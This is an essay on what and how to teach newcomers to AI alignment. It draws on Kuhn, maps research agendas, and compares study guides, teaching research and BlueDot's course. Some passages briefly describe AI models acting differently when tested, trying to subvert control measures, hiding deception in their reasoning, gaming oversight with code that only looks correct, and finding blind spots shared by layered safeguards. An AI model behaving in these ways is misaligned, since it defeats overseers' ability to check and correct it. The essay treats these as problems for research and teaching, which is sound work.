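# What to Teach Newcomers to AI Alignment, a Field Without a Settled Paradigm

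## What does it mean to call alignment preparadigmatic, and how do people learn it?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also includes company procedures, technical standards and law. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as the technical problem of keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values, even under attack and in conditions unlike those of their training. In most of machine learning, researchers try to get a system to do something and can measure their success with a benchmark. Alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do certain things, even when someone pushes it to, and a capable model may behave well in a test only because it detects that it is being tested. It is therefore hard to tell when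 anyone has solved part of the problem, and researchers disagree about how to divide the problem into parts.

People in AI alignment often call the field "preparadigmatic". Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note on the word, defines it in the usual way, as lacking a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and rational choice are, and applies the word both to that specialty and to alignment as a whole. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, whose theory of how sciences develop was in large part a theory of how students learn them.

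### Kuhn's terms, and optics before Newton

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement that was impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and that left them plenty of problems to work on. He called the research they then do based on that achievement "normal science".

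Kuhn used the word "paradigm" in several senses. Wray's teaching guide, *Thomas Kuhn, The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, separates three: a solved problem that serves as a template for others, a theory, and the whole network of theory, values and goals behind a scientist's daily work. Alignment researchers usually mean something close to the broadest of these, the shared problems, methods and model solutions that let people in a field build on one another's work. For a teacher, the most important sense is the solved problem, which Kuhn later called an "exemplar". Wray's example is Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbit for Mars. Astronomers adapted it to the other planets, to moons and to comets, and each adaptation took some ingenuity.

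Optics before Newton is an example of a field without any of this. One school held that light was particles coming off bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another that it was an interaction of that medium with something the eye sent out. Others combined these ideas. Each school treated the phenomena its own theory explained best as central, and explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. No writer could take a common body of belief for granted, so each started again from the foundations, chose experiments fairly freely, and wrote as much to refute the other schools as to describe light. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on their findings, but thought their work added up to "something less than science". After Newton's *Opticks*, eighteenth-century physicists broadly agreed that light consisted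 of particles, so they could study narrower questions, such as whether those particles press on the bodies they strike.

### What a physics teacher has

Kuhn wrote in a 1969 postscript that all physicists begin with the same exemplars, such as the inclined plane, the conical pendulum, Kepler's orbits, and instruments like the calorimeter. He noted that science students often report understanding a chapter perfectly and then being unable to do the problems at the end, although philosophers had tended to regard such problems as practice in applying a theory the student already knew. Students usually get past this difficulty by seeing that the new problem resembles one they have already met. Newton's second law, *f = ma*, takes different forms for a falling body, a pendulum, coupled oscillators and a gyroscope, so a student who has only the formula does not yet know how to pick out the forces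 and masses in an unfamiliar situation.

Researchers work the same way. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens treated a swinging solid body as a collection of Galileo's pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli later worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by modeling the flow on Huygens's pendulum. The entry *Thomas Kuhn* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that scientists judge a proposed solution by its similarity to the exemplar, so a physics student learns a standard of quality along with the technique.

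Alignment researchers would not agree on a list of central problems to teach. Exercises with known answers exist for particular techniques, but nobody has aligned a system far more capable than people, so textbooks can't include a worked solution to the problem many researchers care about most. The field also has no accepted theory that would determine the order of topics.

Published papers are an unreliable substitute. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study had only one coder, and with ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs from zero to about 28%. It also misses checks made after publication. Still, a teacher who uses a recent result as a model solution often can't tell from the paper whether anyone else has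 confirmed it.

### How a field gets a paradigm

Alignment most resembles early optics in its disputes over foundations. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with their models. By contrast, *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the entire current approach to AI as apparently a dead end for alignment, however well it works for building capable systems. People who disagree about whether the current approach can work are unlikely to give a newcomer the same first exercise.

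Alignment researchers might still agree on a good deal. Dovetail calls the field preparadigmatic but adds that researchers do recognise a common cluster of phenomena and problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is an international list of such problems, with headings like system evaluations, loss-of-control risk assessment and verification. But these headings are broad, and people can agree on one while disagreeing about what would count as a solution. Having conferences and courses doesn't show that alignment has a paradigm either. Kuhn took specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum as the usual signs of a first paradigm, but he made an exception for fields such as medicine and law, which exist to meet an outside need, and alignment looks like another such field.

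Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks a paradigm wins because its supporters get results that impress rival schools, on problems those schools already thought important. Kwa therefore thinks researchers should talk to other schools mostly to find out which problems they care about, and then work on those problems with their own approach. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field are often advised instead to put a lot of effort into explaining their frame, tools and strategy to one another so that a shared view can form, but Kwa thinks this advice misreads Kuhn.

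Kuhn's history of electricity supports Kwa. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group thought of it as a fluid, which gave several members the idea of bottling it. This led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, even though it never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. The field made this progress before anyone had solved everything or persuaded the other electricians to adopt a new vocabulary.

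Electricians of every school could handle a Leyden jar, but nobody has built the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A person who regards current methods as a dead end can admire an experiment on today's models without counting it as progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kuhn also saw that supporters of competing paradigms may not agree on which problems a paradigm should solve. Kwa's advice seems right as a reading of Kuhn, but it will probably work best between groups that already run experiments on the same kinds of model.

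### The spread of agendas

The widest recent map of the field is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025. It divides the work into research agendas, linked sets of questions and methods that a person or group pursues over years. By the count in Shallow Review's *Methodology* there were about 70 of them, with some 800 links to papers, posts and organisations, against about 300 links in 2024. The reviewers put the increase down both to growth in the field and to a harder search. A few entries give an idea of the range:

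| Agenda | What its researchers do | Outputs in the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Attack current models and see what they do | 57 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret | 44 |
| Control | Look for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert safety measures | 22 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | 17 |
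| Agent foundations | Clarify and formalise concepts such as agency | 10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Work out which brain circuits produce human social and moral instincts | 6 |
| Debate | Have AI systems argue, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend | 6 |
| Scientist AI | Develop models that help with science without acting as agents | 2 |

These counts are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they mostly captured work that already fits into a paper, which tends to undercount early-stage thinking. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in the review, reported that three titles listed for its work appeared to have been made up by an AI, although the links were correct. The number of outputs also doesn't track how many people work on an agenda. The reviewers guess that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at the large companies, work on "iterative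 alignment", which means adjusting models by training on their outputs. They call this agenda leaderless and unselfconscious, and contrast it with Anthropic's very coherent work on circuits inside networks.

The way the reviewers sorted the agendas may be more useful to a syllabus writer than the counts. In 2024 their top-level categories were "control" and "understanding". A year later they were "black-box" and "white-box" work, according to whether researchers look inside the model. The reviewers expect to revise the scheme again, whereas a physics department does not have to reorganize mechanics every year. Their methods page points to eighteen other reviews and taxonomies. They also matched agendas to a list of core problems, 24 of them to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to the difficulty of building a system that accepts correction. But the website of the *Shallow Review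 of Technical AI Safety, 2025* labels that list "noncanonical" and ties it to one particular view of the field.

### Is interpretability more settled?

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs, perhaps has the best claim to a paradigm. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey (2025) argued that the field has always had one, because it inherited the paradigm of computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of cognition through networks of simple units. It took from them the idea that a network represents things and that a representation can spread over many neurons, along with many of its methods. For example, researchers search for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, roughly as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959. They also switch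 off part of a network to see what changes, as earlier researchers did by burning or cooling parts of brains.

Sharkey sees two "waves" within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could contribute simply by showing that networks had interpretable structure. They then ran into neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In the second, from 2022, many of them adopted the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, along with a method for separating those features, called sparse dictionary learning. By June 2025 Sharkey thought this second wave had entered a crisis, partly because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a "feature".

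A commenter with a background in neuroscience was only half persuaded, and pointed out that almost every science has experiments in which somebody turns something up or down and observes the effect. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* supports its claim with a thought experiment from neuroscience, in which popular techniques are applied to a microprocessor and fail to reveal its underlying structure, even though people understand microprocessors at every level. Sharkey also concedes that the answer depends on one's perspective, and that interpretability might well count as preparadigmatic when viewed as a branch of machine learning.

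A year and a half later, the evidence is still mixed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out a common vocabulary of features and circuits, and they released code notebooks in which readers reproduce key findings. Those notebooks are about the closest thing alignment has to Kuhn's end-of-chapter problems. Yet Barez and colleagues also describe six research orientations with different goals and assumptions, and they regard the field's standards as still evolving. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against measuring progress by feedback on safety-relevant tasks, saying that when people use this measure alongside understanding, it crowds out understanding. A student can therefore check that a notebook gives the expected output, but two good teachers might disagree about whether that output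 amounts to an explanation.

Part of the argument in the comments on Sharkey's post was about the word "preparadigmatic" itself. Adam Shai, another researcher, guessed that people who call interpretability preparadigmatic mean that it has no good paradigm at present. One participant was happy to say that instead of using the technical term. Another wanted to keep a single word, arguing that fields in this condition form a real category, with consequences for how to do research and build a community in them. Asked what difference it made to working researchers, Sharkey was not sure it made much.

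Whether a field has no paradigm or a poor one makes some difference to teachers. Without a paradigm, they have no exemplars to pass on, whereas a poor paradigm gives them plenty, and students who work through those may become skilled at seeing new problems in a misleading way. Alignment as a whole looks more like a field with no paradigm, and interpretability, if its critics are right, looks more like a field with a poor one.

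### The routes in

Many newcomers begin with self-study, which has no fixed length and often no fixed order. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials*, a page on a forum where alignment researchers publish, gathers dozens of posts, from a 2016 "Superintelligence FAQ" to the 2025 *Shallow review*, which takes 47 minutes to read. A reading course provides an order and a group to debate the material with. Most courses last several weeks, but the LessWrong page also includes a five-day introduction to transformative AI, announced in December 2024.

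A bootcamp is short and intensive, and its exercises are mostly in programming, where answers are easier to check. One example is the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), whose organisers advertised a small version in Oxford in 2023. In a fellowship, such as MATS, a newcomer spends some months on research under a mentor. Sharkey's post ends by inviting readers to apply to work on Sharkey's agenda at MATS. Some universities also teach the subject, usually over a term. Berkeley, for example, has had a course on large language models and machine-learning safety.

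Anyone planning one of these has to make four choices that a physics department can mostly leave to its textbooks. Should newcomers work on open problems, or learn the techniques that researchers use now? Should they start with conceptual work, which uses argument or mathematics to clarify what the problem is, or with empirical work, which means experiments on AI models? Should they survey many agendas or study one in depth? And should they learn research taste, meaning the judgement to choose a problem, follow up the right result and know when to stop, through direct teaching or by doing research?

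## How much should a newcomer study before starting research?

Two experienced researchers have written guides whose answers differ by years. John Wentworth, who does theoretical work on agency, took five or six years to cover most of the material in his 2021 guide. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors newcomers at MATS, allows a month at most in his guide, which he updated in September 2025.

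### The long route and the short one

In the *Study Guide*, Wentworth recommends breadth. He argues that if nobody understands a problem, the field's own tools are probably not enough, or somebody would have understood it by now. The missing tools are likely to come from other fields, and it is hard to know in advance which ones. A first or second exposure to a subject teaches a student its basic ideas and the questions its practitioners ask, and further study adds less and less. The student only has to know enough to notice where a tool might apply and try it roughly.

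The list of subjects starts with foundations. On top of high-school science, these are programming in several very different languages, data structures, linear algebra, mechanics and differential equations, multivariate calculus, convex optimization, Bayesian probability, microeconomics and proof-writing. An imaginary degree in alignment and agent foundations then adds artificial intelligence, machine learning, causality, information theory, algorithms, numerical methods, biology, economics, game theory, control theory, dynamical systems and statistical mechanics, along with a few set books, such as E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Biology is included because cells are agents that evolved, and economics because it has the most developed mathematics of agents interacting. Another seventeen topics, from quantum mechanics to mathematical finance, are for people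 who want to work on hard technical problems in general.

Wentworth wants students to use all this as they learn it. The main habit in the *Study Guide* is to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them. One problem of roughly the right kind, from the discussion under the guide, is how to calculate what an *E. coli* bacterium believes and wants, given only a description of its internal chemical reactions. A student who tries information theory on that, and later control theory, practices applying tools outside the setting where they were taught, which Wentworth thinks most courses neglect. Students also find out which subjects sound very general but never help with anything, as Wentworth thinks is true of much advanced mathematics.

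Nanda's guide is for mechanistic interpretability, and its first stage is a month of basics for people who already know some Python and machine learning. Nanda marks these as essential:

- linear algebra, to the point of thinking fluently in vectors and matrices;
- enough PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, to write a simple transformer (the type of network behind language models) from scratch;
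- activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes;
- linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a concept can be read off a model's internal activity;
- the use, though not the training, of sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into separate features;
- finding the inputs that most excite a given part of a network;
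- one software library for interpretability experiments, and the core exercises in ARENA, a set of coding tutorials.

Students should also read at least one paper closely, but Nanda warns that academic types often spend months on papers before writing any code. He tells students not to bother with most other mathematics unless they enjoy it.

After the month, the student spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. In a typical project, the student repeats a published experiment, such as one showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request, and then tries it on a different model. After each project, the student spends at least an hour going over what went wrong. In the third stage, the projects become sprints of one or two weeks, and the student moves to something new after each one unless the work is going very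 well.

Nanda bases this order on how quickly each skill gets feedback. Someone who writes and debugs an experiment finds out within minutes or hours whether it worked. Each lesson about when to abandon a project takes weeks, and learning to come up with good ideas takes months. Nanda therefore leaves research taste for later and tells beginners to take their first ideas from a mentor or a paper.

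Nanda's month and Wentworth's five or six years make their disagreement look larger than it is. Wentworth's figure counts from high school and includes four years of college, which many of Nanda's readers have already finished. A computer science graduate has covered a good part of Wentworth's foundations before Nanda's month begins. Wentworth also says that nobody needs to study everything on the list, and learned most of it because a problem required it. Both put breadth before depth. They do disagree about a graduate who knows linear algebra, probability and programming but not economics, control theory or statistical mechanics. Nanda would have this person doing small experiments within weeks, while Wentworth would see the missing subjects as a gap.

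The best evidence for either guide would be a record of what its followers went on to do, but little exists. One reader returned to the comments under the *Study Guide* four years later and reported having studied more or less the whole list. The reader had found the toolkit fun and very useful for modeling the world, but did not yet know whether it would help improve the world. Nanda reports that people totally new to interpretability can often publish at a top conference after a few months in the MATS stream. This success is better documented, but Nanda selects those people and meets them every week, so it is weak evidence about how well a month of basics followed by projects done alone would work.

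### Kwa's objection

After about a year of preparing for alignment research, Thomas Kwa objected to the long route in *build knowledge base first or backchain*, a LessWrong thread about how much to learn in advance and how much to pick up by working backwards from a problem. He thought that going through Wentworth's list puts too much background study before work on the problem itself and still leaves out the hard part.

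Kwa gives the example of a researcher who wants to design an AI agent with some desirable cognitive property. The researcher first has to choose a property, such as conservatism, which is roughly a disposition to avoid drastic or unfamiliar actions. The researcher then has to define it formally or reject the idea. These steps are philosophy, and they come before there is anything to prove. Studying Jaynes, dynamical systems and economics might suggest ideas, but it doesn't teach anyone how to take these steps, and Kwa expected that theorems from someone with only this preparation would probably be useless.

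Kwa added that students in a field with a paradigm learn exactly the mathematics that has already proved useful, while those in a field without one may eventually need everything that could be useful. But it seems "a bit perverse" to learn it all before looking at the smaller problems other people have isolated, which would narrow the list a great deal. Kwa would learn linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms first and everything else as needed, and would try to start posing and solving small problems as soon as possible. For conceptual work, Kwa suggested half a PhD or a period of working with somebody experienced. Half a PhD takes a couple of years, so this route can still be long, but the time is spent on supervised research rather than textbooks.

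In the thread *build knowledge base first or backchain*, a user called CharlesRW makes the best case for studying first. CharlesRW grants that starting with a problem saves time and gives research experience directly, but worries that people who learn a piece of mathematics only to get past an obstacle meet it in an unusual case and may build their whole understanding around that case. The mathematics then fits poorly with everything else they know and does not come to mind when it would help. Students who take a subject in its own order see its standard cases and how each result led to the next, which gives them some sense of what progress is like. They are also under less pressure to finish quickly. CharlesRW recommends learning linear algebra, probability and similar basics as subjects in their own right, and learning roughly what each other theory is about, then returning to it when a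 problem requires it.

This is a good answer to Kwa on mathematics, and it matters most for Wentworth's purposes, because a tool that a student can use in only one setting won't help in an unfamiliar one. It is a weaker answer on the philosophical steps. The long route's habit of trying tools on hard problems does seem to give some practice in those steps, since anyone who tries to define what a bacterium wants has to choose and discard definitions. But a student working alone can settle on a bad definition and never find out, which is presumably why Kwa wanted an experienced person present.

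All of them would teach linear algebra and some probability early, and would require beginners to know how to program before starting research. They disagree about the second and third years.

### Experiments on the order of teaching

Education researchers have spent decades on a similar question, whether students should get an explanation before they try to solve problems. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) makes the strongest argument for explaining first, based on the limits of working memory, where conscious thinking takes place. People can hold perhaps four to seven new items there but can work with only two or three, and they lose nearly all of them within 30 seconds unless they rehearse them. These limits don't apply to material already in long-term memory. For example, chess masters can reproduce a position from a real game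 after a brief look, but they do no better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random.

A novice who has to search for a solution therefore uses up mental capacity needed for learning, and can work at problems for a long time while learning almost nothing. In experiments from the 1980s, algebra students learned more by studying worked examples than by solving equivalent problems themselves, and other researchers have since found the same with many kinds of students and material. Kirschner and colleagues also argue against the assumption that the way to learn a science is to do what scientists do, which sounds a lot like common advice in alignment. They argue that experts work as they do because of knowledge they have accumulated slowly, and that a beginner doesn't gain this knowledge by copying the activity.

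Some of Kirschner and colleagues' evidence comes from medicine, where training has to prepare people for cases without an answer key. About 60 North American medical schools had adopted problem-based learning, in which groups of students diagnose common symptoms under a tutor who is told not to solve the problems for them. The best-known review, from 1993, found that these students scored lower on basic science and studied longer hours. They got better ratings for clinical performance but ordered more unnecessary tests. Another review that year found no difference in problem-solving ability. Kirschner and colleagues also report that less able students who choose loosely guided courses tend to like them even though they learn less from them, so a newcomer's enthusiasm for learning by doing isn't much evidence that it works.

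Guidance helps students less as they learn more, and eventually the effect reverses. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* reports that novices understood extracts from Shakespeare better with a modern translation and explanations under each line, while Shakespeare experts did better with the bare text. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Strong support improved learning by about 0.51 standard deviations for students with little prior knowledge, compared with weak support, but students with a lot of prior knowledge learned about 0.43 more with weak support. The effect was largest in higher education. These findings can't be used to set a date for starting research, because prior knowledge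 is a matter of degree and the studies don't identify how much of it a student needs before weak support works better.

Other researchers have found that struggling with a problem before getting an explanation can help. Manu Kapur developed a method called productive failure, in which students first attempt a problem they lack the concepts to solve, usually fail, and then get a lesson that builds on their attempts. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, between students who tried problems before instruction and students who got the instruction first. About half were true experiments. In the rest, whole classes took one version or the other, and the versions often differed in more than their order. Most students were in the sixth to tenth grades or at university, and nearly three quarters of the comparisons involved mathematics or physics.

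| Outcome or group | Average difference, in standard deviations (positive favours problem solving first) |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding of concepts, and transfer to new problems | 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) |
| The same, where the design followed productive failure closely | 0.37 to 0.58 |
| Carrying out a taught procedure | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) |
| Pupils in second to fifth grade | −0.09 |

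Sinha and Kapur also give an estimate of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias. Such corrections usually make an effect smaller, and this one uses only the statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure. Even that may be a little high, because they searched for studies among papers that cite Kapur's own work. *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* reports two fully randomised experiments on the same question, with Year 5 pupils learning about energy-efficient lighting. Sinha and Kapur themselves take that work as a sign that the benefit of struggling first may shrink as the material gets more complex.

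*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news release from ETH Zurich, describes a university course in which students could try extra problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did so. The course's pass rate had historically been about 55%, and the release puts the success rate of those who did the problems 20 percent higher. But students who volunteer for extra problems are probably more likely to pass anyway.

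### What carries over to research

In nearly all these studies, somebody already knows the answer. Even in productive failure, students struggle for about a lesson before a teacher shows them the standard solution, and they benefited more when the teacher built on what they had tried. A newcomer who struggles with how to formalise conservatism gets no such lesson afterwards. The outcome measured is also a test score, usually after a few hours or days, while a researcher's choice of preparation affects their work for years. So these experiments give neither side of the teaching debate direct evidence about when to begin research.

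They do apply to the part of a newcomer's preparation that has known answers, which includes all of Nanda's essentials and most of Wentworth's subjects. A beginner in linear algebra or activation patching should probably get good explanations and worked examples, perhaps after a short attempt at the problem, and shouldn't have to work the technique out from a research project. This support should be gradually withdrawn as the student learns more. Nanda's order fits this quite well, because the tutorials come with solutions, and an early project that repeats a published experiment still gives the student a result to check against. Starting with an original question in the first week is a riskier way to learn by doing.

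For skills that apply across subjects, such as changing only one variable at a time in an experiment, Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis found a small advantage for teaching first. This may be their most relevant result for research. One explanation they discuss is that the problem doesn't show students what they are doing wrong. Students may be trying to produce an impressive outcome when they should be finding out what caused it, and may not notice the mistake. People new to research make the same mistake, so it makes sense to teach them experimental controls rather than leave them to discover controls for themselves.

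None of this shows that more background always makes later learning faster. Researchers who pooled 8,776 effect sizes found that students who knew more at the start also tended to know more at the end (a correlation of 0.53). But prior knowledge had almost no average relation to how much of the remaining material they learned (about −0.06). In individual settings, that second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. These studies did not measure whether students had ideas to draw on, which is what Wentworth's claim is about. Still, a student who delays research for another year of courses because more background should generally help later is relying on a principle that is true in some settings and false in others.

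### A model of study time

A small model, with invented numbers, makes it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a person has *T* years in total and spends the first *s* of them studying. The remaining *T* − *s* years go to research, and the person's output per year rises with study towards a ceiling of 1:

output = (*T* − *s*)(1 − e^(−*s*/2))

One year of study brings the person to 39% of the ceiling, two years to 63%, and five and a half years to 94%. Early study therefore pays well and later study pays less, as Wentworth says of any single subject. Each extra month of study improves all the research that follows but leaves less time for it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the gain and the loss balance:

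*T* = *s* + 2(e^(*s*/2) − 1)

With two years available, the best *s* is about 0.9 years, and with ten years it is about 3, so five times as much time justifies only a little over three times as much study. The exact choice of *s* also matters less when more time is available. With ten years, studying for two or four years instead of three reduces output by between 5% and 7%, but with two years, studying for a year and a half reduces it by about a third.

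People who want to do their research before powerful AI arrives should therefore study less if they expect it soon than if they expect it late. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten gets the highest average output by studying for three years, but will produce nothing if it arrives in two. This calculation assumes that a year's work is equally valuable in both cases, which someone worried about the early arrival may well reject.

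In this model, one guide's five and a half years of study would be best only for somebody with about 35 years available, and the other's one month only for somebody with about two months. The second result is absurd because the formula ignores how much people learn while doing research, which Nanda's plan depends on.

The formula can be extended by assuming that a year of research teaches some fraction *r* of what a year of study teaches. Output per year then keeps rising after the person stops studying. Setting *r* to zero gives the original formula.

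| Years available | Best study time if research teaches nothing | Best study time if research teaches half as fast as study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 1.9 years | 1.0 years |
| 10 | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 4.4 years | 1.4 years |

In the last column, the best study time levels off as the person's available years increase, and it never exceeds 2 ln(1/*r*), which is about 1.4 years when *r* is one half. If people learn as fast from research as from study, the best study time is zero. In practice, people need some minimum amount of study before they can learn anything from research, and Nanda's month is an attempt to find that minimum for people who already know programming and some machine learning.

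The model also omits the risk behind Kwa's objection. It assumes all output has some value, so it cannot represent a person who studies for years and then proves theorems about the wrong thing. It also omits what people learn about themselves. Someone who tries a small project in the first month may discover that they dislike the work, which is very useful to know if they would otherwise have spent three years preparing for it. Wentworth's list, on the other hand, is partly a bet on one rare and important idea from an unexpected field, and a smooth curve with a ceiling poorly describes the value of such an idea.

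Nobody has measured *r* for alignment research, but it probably varies by area. In interpretability, a student can run an experiment, see that a guess was wrong and try another within hours. Students may well learn faster from this kind of research than from a textbook, and a month of basics seems about right for someone with the background Nanda assumes. A beginner who works alone on the theory of agency may go a year without learning whether an idea was any good. That person learns slowly from research, so a longer period of study makes more sense. An experienced collaborator who points out bad ideas within a week would speed up the learning, and would probably help the beginner more than another year of courses.

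## Should courses teach open problems or current techniques?

An eight-week course can cover only a small part of what an alignment researcher might need, so its designers have to decide how to divide the time between unsolved problems and current methods. Scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check, is a good example because people have taught it both ways.

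*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a paper that many newcomers have read, defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. For example, if developers can't tell whether a long program is correct, they may reward a model for writing one that only looks correct. The paper adds that experiments on this problem are hard to design without systems that broadly exceed human abilities.

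BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses on AI safety, taught oversight mainly as an open problem in 2023. In *Unit 4*, students read about why oversight is difficult before studying one proposed solution, iterated amplification. People using this method split a hard task into pieces they can check, train a model on the pieces, and then use the model's help to tackle a harder task. Students had to know the method's assumptions, evidence and limitations. The designers also told students to focus more on the problem in *Measuring Progress* than on its experimental design, sandwiching. In sandwiching, researchers choose a subject in which a model knows more than lay people but less than experts. The lay people try to get good answers with the model's help, and the researchers use the experts' knowledge to check whether they succeeded.

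A course on techniques would reverse these priorities and have students run a sandwiching experiment. They would pick a set of questions, test some people with and without a chatbot, and compare both results with the chatbot's own. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023), a facilitator's notes on the BlueDot course, describes such an experiment, in which people using an unreliable chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Students could repeat this in a few days and would know whether it had worked. But they might never ask what to do when no expert can check the answers, which is the reason for studying oversight. Students on a course about open problems could explain that difficulty well without ever having tested a model.

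### One course from 2022 to now

BlueDot's course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge. A BlueDot co-founder recalls in *How educational courses help build fields* that newcomers kept turning up, couldn't follow the papers and left. In 2020 the usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, so each person had to work out a picture of the field from scratch. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student, wrote a curriculum to fix this.

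The 2022 version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* covered reasons to worry about advanced AI in roughly the first half and proposed solutions in the second. Ngo did not try to teach programming, and many of the exercises had no standard answer. One was to design a toy experiment to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do something unwanted in a new situation. Another was to invent a new test of whether a neural network plans ahead.

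Later versions gave more of the syllabus to techniques:

| Version | How the designers divided the subject | Oversight | Agent foundations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Arguments and threats, then proposed solutions | One week, on splitting up tasks | Shared a week with governance and careers |
| 2023 | Two units on ways that training can go wrong, then proposed solutions | Two units, with 3 hours 20 minutes of core reading | An alternative to the governance week |
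| 2024 | Mostly by technique, after two introductory units | One unit, with 1 hour 40 minutes of core reading | No unit |
| Current | By type of intervention: training, detecting danger, understanding models, minimising harm | Part of a lesson called "More safety techniques" | No unit |

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* still had a unit named after goal misgeneralisation and one on reward misspecification, which means rewarding a system for the wrong thing. The 2024 list had units on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), on robustness, unlearning and control, and on mechanistic interpretability. Each unit came with a question, such as how to scale human feedback for more powerful models, so the problems had not disappeared. The headings in the current outline, on the page for BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, are mostly things a safety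 team might do.

The core reading changed as well. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* from 2024 required students to read the original papers on amplification and on debate between AI systems. In the current course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* makes debate optional, and its three core resources, including an introduction to oversight, take 25 minutes in total. Jones (2024) found in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that more than 20 participants rarely read the same optional resource, so most students will not read a paper once it becomes optional.

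Students today are supposed to learn about both problems and methods. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* promises a survey of "the major open problems", but the topics it lists are human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, control and oversight, most of which are kinds of method. The course is mainly reading, writing and discussion, with two hours on interpretability in practice. Its graduates will know what the main techniques are for, but most will need more practice before they can use them.

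### BlueDot's reasons

Some of the changes had ordinary causes. BlueDot Impact (2024) explained that it added the session on robustness, unlearning and control in June because researchers were actively working on these subjects and participants had asked about them. Control had also fitted awkwardly into the governance week, and the extra session brought the course to eight sessions, the same number as most of BlueDot's other courses.

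In explaining its 2025 redesign, BlueDot Impact (2025) said it was surprised by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model announced in December 2024, and decided that its courses were not comprehensive enough for the pace of progress. Its staff then interviewed more than 50 experts, mainly about strategy: when AI might pose major risks, how much it would cost to control, how fast dangerous capabilities would spread, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The interviews support offering courses on governance and on society's defences as well as on alignment, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a technical course should begin with problems or methods.

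BlueDot's stated aim of building "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers" is a better reason to teach techniques. An organisation hiring someone to test models for dangerous capabilities will want a person who knows the current tests. BlueDot also helps participants find jobs and fellowships, and knowledge of current methods is probably easier to show in an interview than a good understanding of an unsolved problem.

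However, the framework behind the new courses depends on an open question. BlueDot adopted "defence in depth", which places several safeguards between a dangerous system and a disaster, but it is unknown whether those safeguards would fail independently. If each of five safeguards misses one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in 100,000 gets past all five. If the same blind spot causes every failure, one in ten does. A capable model that understood its safeguards might find such a blind spot. Students who learn the safeguards one unit at a time should therefore also learn to ask what could defeat several at once.

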